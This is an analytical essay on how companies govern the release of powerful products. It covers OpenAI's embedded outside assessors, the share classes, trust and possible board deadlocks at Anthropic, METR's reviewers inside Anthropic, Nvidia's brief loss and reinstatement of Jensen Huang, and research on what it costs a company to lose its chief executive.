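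OpenAI has also begun letting outside researchers examine its work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which will examine whether models behave as intended and how well the company's safeguards and monitoring work. Each works in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, within a scope agreed with the company. The rules also cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and disputes.

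The assessors can publish their own conclusions, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Some of these limits are reasonable, since a report on a security flaw could help an attacker. The limits also give the company some influence over what the public learns and when.

On September 12 Altman committed to giving independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, according to Korbak and colleagues. Their letter urged OpenAI not to use their dismissals as an excuse to retreat. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot "much more restrictive" than Altman's promise. An employee who notices something odd can often ask a colleague on another project about it, while an outside assessor may first have to negotiate a wider scope. METR has employee-like access at Anthropic.

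The assessors cannot block a release. They can make it harder for executives to give the SSC an incomplete account, provided the committee sees their findings before OpenAI edits them. They have less legal backing than Meta's privacy assessor, who works under a government order. OpenAI started its program voluntarily and calls it a pilot.

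## Anthropic: a trust that picks directors and founders who hold the votes

The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company it controls. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, splits that power between two groups. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The company's seven co-founders control the vote for the other three. Anthropic had to describe this arrangement to investors in a prospectus when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026.

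### Five classes of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of the prospectus, lists five classes of shares. Two carry a claim on the company's profits, and the other three carry only voting rights.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all Class A shares | Yes |
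| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Electing and removing four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The general vote decides shareholder proposals and elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders' Class F share always carries 50.1% of that vote, however many new Class A shares Anthropic issues. In this respect the founders are more secure than Mark Zuckerberg, who would lose his majority at Meta if he sold enough of his stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, so the seven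 together own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that stake, but they would still control the Class F share even if they gave away 98%.

A majority of the founders must agree on how to vote the Class F share, so no founder controls it alone. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair, are two of the seven founders. If the founders cannot agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if one founder has left and the other six split three to three over a proposal that 60% of Class A votes support, 60% of the Class F votes also go in favor and the proposal passes.

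The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, the group keeps all of its power even if it shrinks. If only three founders were left, two of them could decide every general vote.

According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the board would afterward divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, a structure companies once commonly used to defend against hostile takeovers. Public shareholders would then control the general vote, but that vote would elect only a minority of the board as long as the trust keeps its powers.

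Anthropic's largest business partners have no vote in any of this. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, and both hold nonvoting Class N shares. The seven companies that bought $26 billion of stock in a private sale alongside the public one, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, also hold Class N shares.

Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023 either, and it still helped to defeat the board. Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights that govern when it can draw on certain financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner points out that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. But Anthropic has also committed to spending about $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year after September 30. Directors who wanted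 to hold back a profitable model would have to consider those bills.

### The trustees and their record

The trust has seats for five trustees, and one was empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on national security. Bernanke joined in June 2026 and Stubbs in October.

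Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote for one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. OpenAI's board chose its own successors in much the same way before 2023. Anthropic's trustees must tell the nominating and governance committee of the company's board before making an appointment. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, which stock exchange rules would normally reserve for independent directors. She can do so because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company. The advance notice gives management time to argue against a candidate, but not a veto.

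Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body and "not an AI safety body," and the trustees' backgrounds support that description. Their limited technical expertise may not be a serious fault, since their main job is choosing directors and Bernanke probably judges a candidate's character as well as a computer scientist would. It matters more if a researcher brings them a technical warning and they have to decide whether their directors are taking it seriously enough.

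Most of what outsiders know about the trust's work concerns its appointments. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes each board seat as of early October. The trust had filled three of its four seats, with Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. Anthropic had not announced who chose Liddell, but by elimination it must have been the trust. Jay Kreps resigned from the fourth seat in May, presumably over a conflict of interest, and it was still empty five months later, a long vacancy for a body that chooses only four directors.

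Anthropic also had to notify the trust before certain major actions, such as handing over a sufficiently capable model to someone else or transferring a majority of its shares. In loops's view, this was probably meant to let the trust act through its directors if it disliked the plan. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article from just before the filing, reports that the trust has a stronger power, which is to block important decisions under rules that Anthropic had not disclosed.

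However, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic says in its prospectus that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. Both accounts can be true if the trust blocks a decision by having its four directors vote against it. A private agreement might also give the trust a veto over a few specific matters, such as a sale of the company.

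The trustees reportedly advised Anthropic on one product decision, the limited release of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that the company has not offered to the general public. Management was free to reject the advice. Since Anthropic had its own reasons to be careful with such a model, the episode shows little about what would happen if the trustees wanted more caution than the chief executive.

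No published rule requires decisions about model releases to go to Anthropic's board. Executives and staff normally make them, under the board's supervision. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, both chosen by the trust. OpenAI's SSC has an explicit power to halt a release. Anthropic's directors could also halt one under their general authority over the business, but they would first have to hear about the danger and put the release on their agenda, probably against the wishes of the executives who prepare their papers.

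### A three-to-three vote

Suppose the trust's directors conclude that Dario Amodei is about to release a dangerous model, and that dismissing him is the only way to prevent the release. Dismissal takes a majority of the board, so with all seven seats filled, the trust's four directors could dismiss him without anyone else's support.

With one trust seat empty, as in early October, the board has six directors. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan might vote to dismiss the chief executive, while both Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors elected before the public offering, vote to keep him. The motion would fail because three votes out of six are not a majority.

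Before the offering, the chief executive could break a tied vote if he was also a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. He almost certainly could not have used this power in a vote on his own removal, because he would have had a clear conflict, but a tie would have left him in office anyway.

The tie-break rule was more useful to a chief executive who wanted the board to approve something. If the same six directors split evenly over a looser safety policy, the proposal would ordinarily fail, but the rule would let Amodei pass it. The rule was in the certificate of incorporation Anthropic had before it went public. If the new certificate keeps it, an empty trust seat helps the chief executive both pass and block proposals; otherwise, it only helps him block them.

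Attendance could also decide the outcome. Under Delaware's default rule, a motion passes only if a majority of the directors present vote for it. If Amodei left the room while the others discussed his job, as executives often do, the trust's directors would win by three votes to two. If he stayed and abstained, they would lose, because three is not a majority of six. A board also usually can't act unless more than half of its full number of directors, counting vacant seats, attend the meeting. On a board of seven with one vacancy, three directors could therefore prevent a vote by staying away.

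The trust could end the deadlock by filling its empty seat. It could also replace a director it had chosen who sided with the founders. But Zinner reports that one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. If that seat were the empty one, whoever gives the approval could refuse it and leave the trust with three votes.

If the dismissal succeeded, the founders could not vote out the directors responsible, as Zuckerberg could, because they control only three seats. They could still keep Amodei on the board in one of those seats, where he could question his successor at every meeting. The directors who dismissed him would also need staff support, which OpenAI's directors failed to win in 2023.

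### Who can overrule the trust

Before the public offering, a large majority of Anthropic's shareholders could end the trust and remove the directors it had chosen. Earlier reports put the threshold at 85% of votes. The September version of the certificate did not include this power, according to loops, who concluded that it must be in the trust's private founding agreement. The certificate did allow the trust's special share to become an ordinary one, but only if the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholders consented.

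Some outsiders worried that an investor such as a hedge fund could buy enough shares to reach the threshold with the help of Amazon and Google, end the trust, install managers who cared only about profit, and sell once the price had risen. One suggestion was to count votes by the square root of each holding, so that an investor with 10,000 times as many shares as an employee would have only 100 times as many votes.

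Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, and nobody can win a general vote against the founders if they vote together. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The employees vote through their Class E shares, which Anthropic says vote "only on certain limited matters." Popular AI describes these matters as "specified protections."

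On that reading, employees have a say over both the founders and the trust. The founders can outvote every public shareholder, but they would need their staff's support to overrule the trustees. If Anthropic's employees thought a model was dangerous, they could refuse to work on it.

Founders and staff could also side with the chief executive against the trust. In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with Sam Altman against his directors and threatened to leave. At Anthropic, founders and staff who were equally united would have a formal way to overrule the trust. That would be less chaotic than a mass resignation, but the trustees would still lose to the chief executive's own colleagues. Employees would also own stock whose price might depend on releasing the disputed model.

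Investors could previously use the 85% threshold against the founders' wishes. If it applied to the general vote under the new shares, they could use it only with the founders' agreement, because all the Class A shares together have only 49.9% of the votes. The founders have 50.1%, so they would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes, to reach 85%.

Anthropic has also planned for the trust's share passing to someone who isn't committed to the company's mission. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. That purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, and directors would have considerable freedom in deciding what it required.

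### The case for founder control

Anthropic says in its filing that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." The company expects AI to change so quickly that investors watching quarterly profits could push it into bad decisions. Without special shares, the founders would soon have lost control. Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

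This resembles Goshen and Hamdani's argument that founders need secure control to carry out plans whose value they cannot yet prove. Anthropic can make a stronger version of this argument than Meta can. A founder who gives up profit to delay a dangerous model may look foolish to shareholders for years, because they never see the disaster that the delay prevented. If those shareholders could remove the founder, they might do so even though the delay was the right decision.

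Investors seem willing to accept founder control. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 41% of companies going public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with several share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years of trading, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Three years is too short to show whether the advantage lasts, and admired founders may find it easiest to demand extra votes.

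Critics object that the arrangement lets a few people make decisions that affect everyone else. Popular AI cites the concentration of authority over safety, access and acceptable uses of Claude. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally will not be able to change the result of a shareholder vote. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company indefinitely. He also thinks the prospectus plays down both the dangers of AI and how much profit Anthropic would give up to avoid them.

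Investor pressure is a good reason to take votes away from investors, but it does not justify giving them to founders. Anthropic could have given the deciding share to the trust, which has no money at stake and is already responsible for protecting the mission. The best argument against this is that the trustees would then have controlled every director and every general vote, and almost nobody could have removed them. Two legal scholars had recently warned about guardians in that position.

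### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that Ben & Jerry's would have independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The two sides kept their disagreements private for about two decades. In 2021, over Unilever's objections, the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel.

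Opponents of the decision organized boycotts and filed lawsuits, and seven American states sold nearly $1 billion of their pension funds' Unilever investments. Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week and more than a fifth over six months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories it controls. It later spun off its ice-cream business, so the directors' decisions could no longer cost it money.

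*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), by the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, draws a general lesson from the Ben & Jerry's case. As Gioino describes their argument in an interview with Fried, the directors could impose enormous costs on Unilever without bearing any themselves, and Unilever could not easily remove them. The directors went further than Unilever would tolerate. Unilever then found a way around them, and the licensee ended up with a permanent right to do what they had wanted to stop.

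Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the attempt to dismiss Altman left him in charge and most of the directors behind it lost their seats. Some of the researchers who worried most about safety also left. Fried thinks the present directors of the OpenAI Foundation are no more constrained than those of 2023, though he doesn't expect them to do anything drastic soon.

Fried preferred Anthropic's arrangement because investors could end the trust. Trustees who know this should back down before a dispute escalates, but they can still use their power to push the company in a safer direction. He also liked that the trust chooses only a majority of the directors and that some decisions needed more than a bare majority of the board. According to loops, one earlier version of the certificate required certain matters to be approved by either 61% of directors or the investors' own director.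 On a board of seven, 61% means five votes, one more than the number of directors the trust chooses. That rule was no longer in the certificate by September.

The evidence for this theory is thin. Gioino counts only three companies that have ever given mission guardians power over investors, and Anthropic's had not yet faced a serious test. Fried would want to see it work for ten or fifteen years. Another piece of evidence is that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati each started an AI company after leaving OpenAI, and neither gave it a guardian of this kind. They may have drawn the same lesson as Fried, or they may simply have wanted to control their own companies.

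Unilever's losses are also hard to attribute to the ice-cream dispute alone, because during the same six months the company warned that rising costs would squeeze its profits and made an unpopular bid for a drug company's consumer-health business. The directors' defiance made the result worse from their point of view, but if they had feared dismissal and kept quiet, the Israeli company would probably still have gone on selling the ice cream, though perhaps without permanent rights.

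### Does the power to end the trust defeat its purpose?

Fried expects the guardians to back off "if investors really don't like" what they plan to do. Critics of such a power see this as its main defect. Investors will object most when a refusal would cost them most, but a company most needs a guardian when a dangerous product is very profitable. Trustees who block a model worth $50 million a year but give way over one worth $50 billion protect the public only when refusal costs investors relatively little.

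The strength of this objection depends on the threshold. If ending the trust takes a simple majority, the trustees need the continued support of ordinary investors. If it takes 85%, a group with slightly more than 15% of the votes can keep it in place. Before the public offering, Anthropic's founders and employees might have been such a group. A high threshold lets the trustees make unpopular decisions, but shareholders can still end the trust if nearly all of them think the trustees have lost their judgement.

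The final share structure weakens Fried and Reiter's case for Anthropic. They wanted investors to have a remedy against reckless trustees, but if Mowshowitz is right, public investors can no longer overrule the trust without the support of the founders and employees. In that case, investors have to hope that the founders will act for them. Both groups own Class A shares, so their interests overlap, but the founders have promised to give most of theirs away, and their votes do not depend on keeping them.

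Part of the argument still holds because the trustees, unlike the directors at Ben & Jerry's, have to consider whether founders and staff would unite against them. Fried's other objection applies as much as before. He argued that trustees slow down a fast-moving business, which he compared to throwing sand in the gears, but a company that makes dangerous products may sometimes benefit from the delay.

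The new structure looks like a weaker restraint on the chief executive than the old one. The trust has to supervise Dario Amodei, but his co-founders and employees can overrule it. He could not end the trust by himself, because he is only one of seven founders and his staff might disagree with him. Still, the trustees would have their best chance of restraining him while many of his colleagues shared their doubts. If the leadership were united behind a release, the trustees would have four votes on the board and few allies who could protect them.

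The structure protects the company well from Wall Street. No hedge fund can buy enough shares to remove the trust, and neither Amazon nor Google can vote to do so. The founders have made Anthropic's mission considerably safer if investors are the main threat to it, but their extra votes don't protect against the founders misjudging a danger themselves.

### METR's reviewers inside Anthropic

Trustees and directors can restrain a chief executive only if they know about a danger in time. At Anthropic, some of the best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside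 evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

The comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement sound slightly stronger than it is. Examiners work for a government that can fine a bank or restrict its business, while METR can only publish. Anthropic also chose to let METR in. Still, METR's staff can follow a question from one team to another, while OpenAI's embedded assessors may have to negotiate that access. Their careers also don't depend on Anthropic, as those of its own safety researchers do.

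METR soon used its access to disagree with Anthropic, finding in a review published in November that the company's August 2026 risk report had understated how fast its AI research was accelerating. A separate METR report that month, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to AI systems helping with the research.

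Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making AI that improves AI the core of the business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. He adds that the company does not intend to slow down alone. Faster research means each new model arrives sooner, so staff have less time to find its dangers and directors less time to ask about them. Directors who relied on the August report would have thought they had more time than they did.

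Anthropic has a safety threshold for this kind of acceleration, which is met if the company either observes or expects it. On November 10, five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and said it was not relying on observations of current ones. METR's findings may have prompted the announcement, or Anthropic may have been preparing it already. Because it relied on expectations, the company avoided having to say whether METR was right about the present.

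METR's published report also lacked most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had redacted it, saying that it could help other developers speed up their research. That worry is reasonable, since a competitor with weaker safeguards could use a description of what makes research faster. But "narrow" redactions can then remove the evidence a reader would most want to check. There is less reason to withhold this evidence from the trustees and directors than from the public. Anthropic could give them METR's full reports and let them question its staff without executives in the room, so that they have a second account to compare with the chief executive's.

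## Nvidia: what it costs a company to depend on one person

The dispute at Nvidia in November 2026 was about its chief executive's personal conduct, not a product. Jensen Huang co-founded the company, which makes most of the world's AI chips, and had run it for 33 years. He resigned on November 12 and returned on November 23. The case is still relevant to who can stop a launch, because a board whose leader seems irreplaceable would find it just as hard to dismiss that leader over a dangerous product as over personal conduct.

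Huang owned about 3.5% of Nvidia's shares, each of which carries one vote, as Tully (2026) reports in *Nvidia had no succession plan when Jensen Huang quit*. He therefore did not have the voting power that protects Mark Zuckerberg at Meta.

### Eleven days without Huang

On Sunday, November 8, after press reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang, the board opened an investigation under a committee of independent directors. Nvidia said the board had confidence in him and no reason to believe that national security or company secrets had been compromised. The same day, Huang apologized to staff in *A Message to Our Company* and admitted that he had been unfaithful to his wife. On Tuesday the independent directors hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting U.S. attorney, and his law firm to investigate.

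More reports followed, including some of affairs with two Nvidia employees. On Thursday Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones became the board's first chair. Nvidia gave no reason for the resignation. Five days later Jones said Huang had left voluntarily after disclosing behavior "inconsistent with the company's code of conduct standards and cultural norms," according to The Hitavada's *Hours after Huang offers to return, Nvidia chair says no plan* (2026). It is not public whether the directors had pressed him to go.

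Jones also said that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang and had hired a search firm. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chair says the board will not rehire Huang as CEO* (2026) reports that Huang had said earlier that day he would be "honoured" to return, and that a "Stand With Jensen" campaign was growing. Nvidia's shares fell sharply that week. On Sunday, November 22, President Trump wrote that he hoped Nvidia would take Huang back, according to Orton's *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (2026). The board voted to reinstate him the next day.

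The directors said they had met Huang several times and were satisfied with his candor and ability to lead. Nvidia said they had also received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and were confident that his return posed no risk to national security. Trump said he had "convinced" the board (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). The timing fits his claim, but the directors were also under pressure to reinstate Huang from the falling share price and the campaign, and Nvidia's statement mentions officials only in connection with security.

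The most serious allegation against Huang is still unproven. Two people told Reuters that U.S. intelligence agencies were trying to find out how close one of the women, a Chinese businesswoman, was to China's Ministry of State Security and what she might have passed on. China has rejected the allegation of an espionage operation, and Huang disputes that she was a Chinese asset. The board reinstated him before Nvidia's investigation had finished. The Securities and Exchange Commission had also opened a civil inquiry into whether the company's disclosures had misled investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Nolan cites.

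On December 3 Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee at a hearing on export controls. He apologized for falling short of company standards and said he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, Newsweek reported, but lawmakers signaled they would keep investigating.

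### The argument over his return

The board's critics complain less about the vote on November 23 than about the lack of a succession plan in the years before it. Tully interviewed three former Fortune 500 chief executives, who were astonished that Nvidia had no settled successor to the 63-year-old Huang. One thought the choice of Kress looked like panic, since her career had been in finance and she had apparently never run a business unit. Huang had about 60 direct reports. As a result, nobody else had a wide view of the company, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia has no obvious successor to Jensen Huang* (2026). In Marketplace's *Nvidia did not have a succession plan. Why?* (2026), Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management professor at Santa Clara University, said that boards often think a founder "can't be touched."

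Tejal Patel, whose organization works with union pension funds, also objects to the reinstatement itself. In *Nvidia shows what happens when a board forgets its job* (Patel, 2026), she writes that the directors reportedly gave in to personal pressure from Trump. She thinks the jump in the share price showed that Huang had dazzled investors, because "nothing about the company's prospects had changed." That goes too far, because Huang's return did change Nvidia's prospects if he wins customers and gets a hearing in Washington where Kress would not. Her criticism of the board for letting so much depend on him is stronger.

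The argument for reinstating Huang is that the directors had to act in the interests of the company as it was, however badly they had prepared. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, told Nolan that the board "had no choice." Some investors feared that Nvidia's support for AI start-ups and cloud companies might end without Huang. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chair, did not call for Huang's return but advised against hiring an outsider because Nvidia was "too complicated." The board had also found no sign that Huang had given away secrets. If the affairs were his only misconduct, removing him permanently might have cost shareholders an enormous sum to punish private failings, although a chief executive's relationships with employees are not purely private.

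Others doubted that Nvidia needed Huang so badly. Kowitt (2026), in *Jensen Huang may prove that the ‘irreplaceable CEO’ is a myth*, thought the company might show that it could go on without him, and one analyst told Reuters that Huang's team was capable and would carry on as before. On November 17 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier, for a quarter that had ended in October with Huang still in charge. Those results are therefore no guide to how Nvidia would do under someone else, and eleven days under Kress were too few to judge by.

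Huang's resignation had briefly looked like a success for ordinary corporate governance. On November 16, Whitehead and Nash (2026) wrote in *The resignation of Jensen Huang marks the end of an era* that Nvidia's single class of shares kept Huang accountable to an independent board, unlike the founders of SpaceX and Anthropic. Huang returned a week later. Equal voting rights had protected the directors from him but had not made him easier to replace.

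His return also puts the directors in the awkward position of still investigating a man they have just declared fit to lead. If they find serious misconduct, they may have to remove him again. But they have made changes that should outlast the scandal. Nvidia is recruiting a chief compliance officer who will report to a committee of the board, and a new committee of independent directors oversees export controls.

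### Putting a price on one person

Key-person risk is hard to measure because nobody can compare the same company with and without its leader. Listed American companies must describe their main risks in their annual reports. In its report, Nvidia warned that it depended heavily on longstanding executives and that poor succession planning could harm it, according to Singh in *Jensen Huang and the Price of Betting on One Man*. Many companies print a similar warning. Investors can learn from it that the risk exists but not how large it is, and Nvidia's directors could approve it each year without choosing a successor.

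To estimate what a leader's departure costs a company, researchers take the change in its share price when the news breaks and subtract the change in the market as a whole. On November 12, Nvidia's shares fell 4.34% and the S&P 500 index fell 0.35%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026). By this measure, Huang's departure cost shareholders about 4% of the company's value. On the day he returned, the shares were up about 34% by midday and the index was up 5%, a difference of 29 percentage points. A 34% rise from Nvidia's November 17 value of $3.8 trillion would be about $1.3 trillion.

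The two estimates differ so much partly because investors had begun to expect his departure before it happened. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026) reports that Nvidia had already lost about $800 billion that week by early trading on the day of the announcement. The larger estimate is flawed because it includes investors' relief that Nvidia was back in the president's favor, which could affect its chip exports, and because Nvidia is big enough to have lifted the index itself. Prices also swing too much to read precisely. On November 12 the shares fell as much as 14% at the open and recovered most of that within hours.

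Even a perfect measurement would capture only the gap between the leader and the successor investors expect. Apple's shares fell less than 1% the day after Steve Jobs resigned in August 2011. Investors surely thought Jobs was important, but they had expected the news because he was seriously ill, and they had seen his successor, Tim Cook, run Apple during Jobs's three medical leaves.

Competitors can gain from a company's loss. Shares in two other chipmakers, AMD and Broadcom, rose more than 5% on the day Huang resigned. An investor with shares in all three companies lost less than one who held only Nvidia, and AI developers could still have bought chips.

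### Deaths and hospital stays

Most chief executives leave because business is bad or the board has found someone better, so comparing companies before and after an ordinary departure is a poor way to measure the chief executive's own effect. Researchers learn more from illnesses and sudden deaths, which are rarely related to the company's performance.

Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon matched hospital records to the accounts of nearly 13,000 Danish companies for *Do CEOs Matter? Evidence from Hospitalization Events* (2020). Profitability and investment fell when the chief executive was in the hospital. Long stays cut the annual return on assets by roughly a percentage point. The effect was larger at growing companies, family-controlled companies and companies in industries that depend on skilled staff. Hospital stays by other senior executives had no similar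 effect. In an earlier paper on Danish companies, the same researchers found that profits also fell after a chief executive's child or spouse died, which suggests that the leader's attention matters as well as their presence.

Most of these companies were small, and a business with 30 employees probably depends more on its leader than one with 30,000. A hospital stay is also temporary, and the company usually waits for the leader to recover instead of appointing someone else. The study therefore measures what a company loses while its leader is absent. It might lose less with a good replacement.

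Changes in share prices after a chief executive dies give a closer measure of what it costs to replace one. In *Good and Bad CEOs*, Dirk Jenter, Egor Matveyev and Lukas Roth studied several hundred deaths of chief executives at American listed companies. Share prices fell by several percent on average after the sudden death of a young chief executive, but tended to rise when an old, long-serving one died. Investors apparently thought that some companies would be better off under almost anyone else. If they were right, boards had kept those leaders too long, perhaps out of loyalty or because they overestimated the cost of replacing them.

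Investors do not always treat founders as irreplaceable. In 1985 Bruce Johnson and three colleagues published a study of about 50 sudden deaths of senior executives. Share prices rose on average when the executive had founded the company, possibly because the death opened the way for a takeover. Timothy Quigley, Craig Crossland and Robert Campbell later studied 240 unexpected deaths of chief executives between 1950 and 2009 and found that share prices moved further, up or down, in the later decades.

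Investors also value the people who supervise chief executives. Bang Dang Nguyen and Kasper Meisner Nielsen found that a company's shares fell by 0.85% on average after an independent director died suddenly, which is a large drop for the loss of one part-time board member.

### Ways to depend less on one leader

The simplest protection is key-person insurance. The company takes out a life or disability policy on an executive and collects if that person dies or can no longer work. The money can support a small business while it looks for a replacement, and lenders sometimes require such a policy. No insurer could cover the loss Nvidia would suffer. More importantly for disputes over products, an ordinary policy pays nothing if the chief executive resigns or is dismissed by the board.

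An emergency succession plan names the person who would take over if a company lost its chief executive without warning. McDonald's had a successor ready when its chief executive, Jim Cantalupo, died suddenly in April 2004, and its directors appointed Charlie Bell, the chief operating officer, within hours. The New York Stock Exchange requires companies to adopt guidelines that cover succession in an emergency, but Nvidia trades on Nasdaq, which has no equivalent rule. Tully could not establish whether Kress's appointment followed a plan or the directors improvised it.

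Preparing a permanent successor takes years, because a candidate has to run large parts of the business and make some mistakes. Jill Fisch, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Marketplace that a chief executive may not want to give up that much power. A named heir can become a rival, and executives the board passed over may leave. Huang has defended having many direct reports as a way to avoid layers of management, and information probably does reach him faster. But the arrangement leaves nobody else with practice at running the whole company.

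Jay Aldebert, who advises small and mid-sized businesses, recommended replacing a founder with a team that shares responsibilities. "The mistake after a founder is looking for another founder," he said in *Who could replace Jensen Haung as Nvidia CEO?* (Silverman, 2026). The research on powerful chief executives suggests that sharing responsibility would make results steadier, but Nvidia's shareholders had done extremely well from Huang's bets.

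### When a threat to dismiss is credible

A board can threaten to dismiss a chief executive who insists on a harmful product, but the threat is credible only if losing the leader would hurt the company less than keeping the leader and accepting the product.

Suppose directors expect a product to lose their company $3 billion, mostly in lawsuits, but think that dismissing the chief executive to stop it would cost $8 billion in lost customers, departing staff and delay. Dismissal would leave the company $5 billion worse off than allowing the launch. A chief executive who knows this has little reason to believe a threat of dismissal and will launch the product.

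Now suppose the company has spent $200 million over several years preparing a deputy, and dismissing the chief executive would cost only $2 billion. The board would rather do that than give in, and a chief executive who values the job more than the product will drop the product. The company keeps its leader and avoids the $3 billion loss, which is many times what it spent preparing the deputy, even though the deputy never takes the job.

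This reasoning protects the public only as far as the directors count the public's losses. Suppose the deputy is less impressive, so that dismissing the chief executive would cost the company $4 billion. The product would cost the company $3 billion and do another $7 billion of harm to customers, for which no court would make the company pay. Directors who considered only the company's money would still give in, because the dismissal would cost more than the product, but they would refuse if they counted the full $10 billion. A public benefit corporation gives directors room to count the harm to customers, and larger legal penalties would push an ordinary board toward the same decision.

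In practice nobody knows these figures. Estimates made within two weeks of each other put Huang's value to Nvidia at anywhere from 4% to about 30% of the company. The loss of a leader affects the share price the same morning, while injuries from a product may take years to reach a court, so a nervous board is likely to give too much weight to losing the leader. Directors also have a personal reason to back down, because they could lose their seats, as most of those who dismissed Sam Altman at OpenAI did after the employees revolted.

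Chief executives can also influence the figures. In 1989 the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny used a model to show how managers can protect their jobs by steering a company into businesses they understand better than any replacement would. The investment can be a good one, as long as it is hard for anyone else to manage. An executive who keeps all the important customer relationships has the same protection, whether intended or not.

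A leader who is expensive to lose can also ask for more money. In the example, the chief executive without a deputy could demand almost $8 billion to stay, and the board would be better off paying than losing him. Tesla's board faced a similar demand from Elon Musk, who also runs several other companies and could take his time and ideas to them. He had said he was uncomfortable building AI and robots at Tesla without about a quarter of its votes. In September 2025 the board proposed to give him up to 423.7 million shares over ten years, about 12% of the company, if Tesla met certain targets. The shares would be worth about $1 trillion if Tesla met them all, including a rise in its market value to $8.5 trillion. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, warned shareholders that Musk might leave if they refused. They approved the proposal in November 2025 with more than 75% of the votes cast.

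The award has a reasonable defense. Musk gets nothing unless Tesla's value rises to $2 trillion, and he must stay for years to receive the shares. To earn the last two portions, he also has to help plan for his own succession, so the board was at least trying to depend on him less. But he has every reason to do this slowly. The targets also include a million robotaxis in commercial service, so a director who wanted to delay the robotaxis because of crashes might also be delaying part of Musk's pay.

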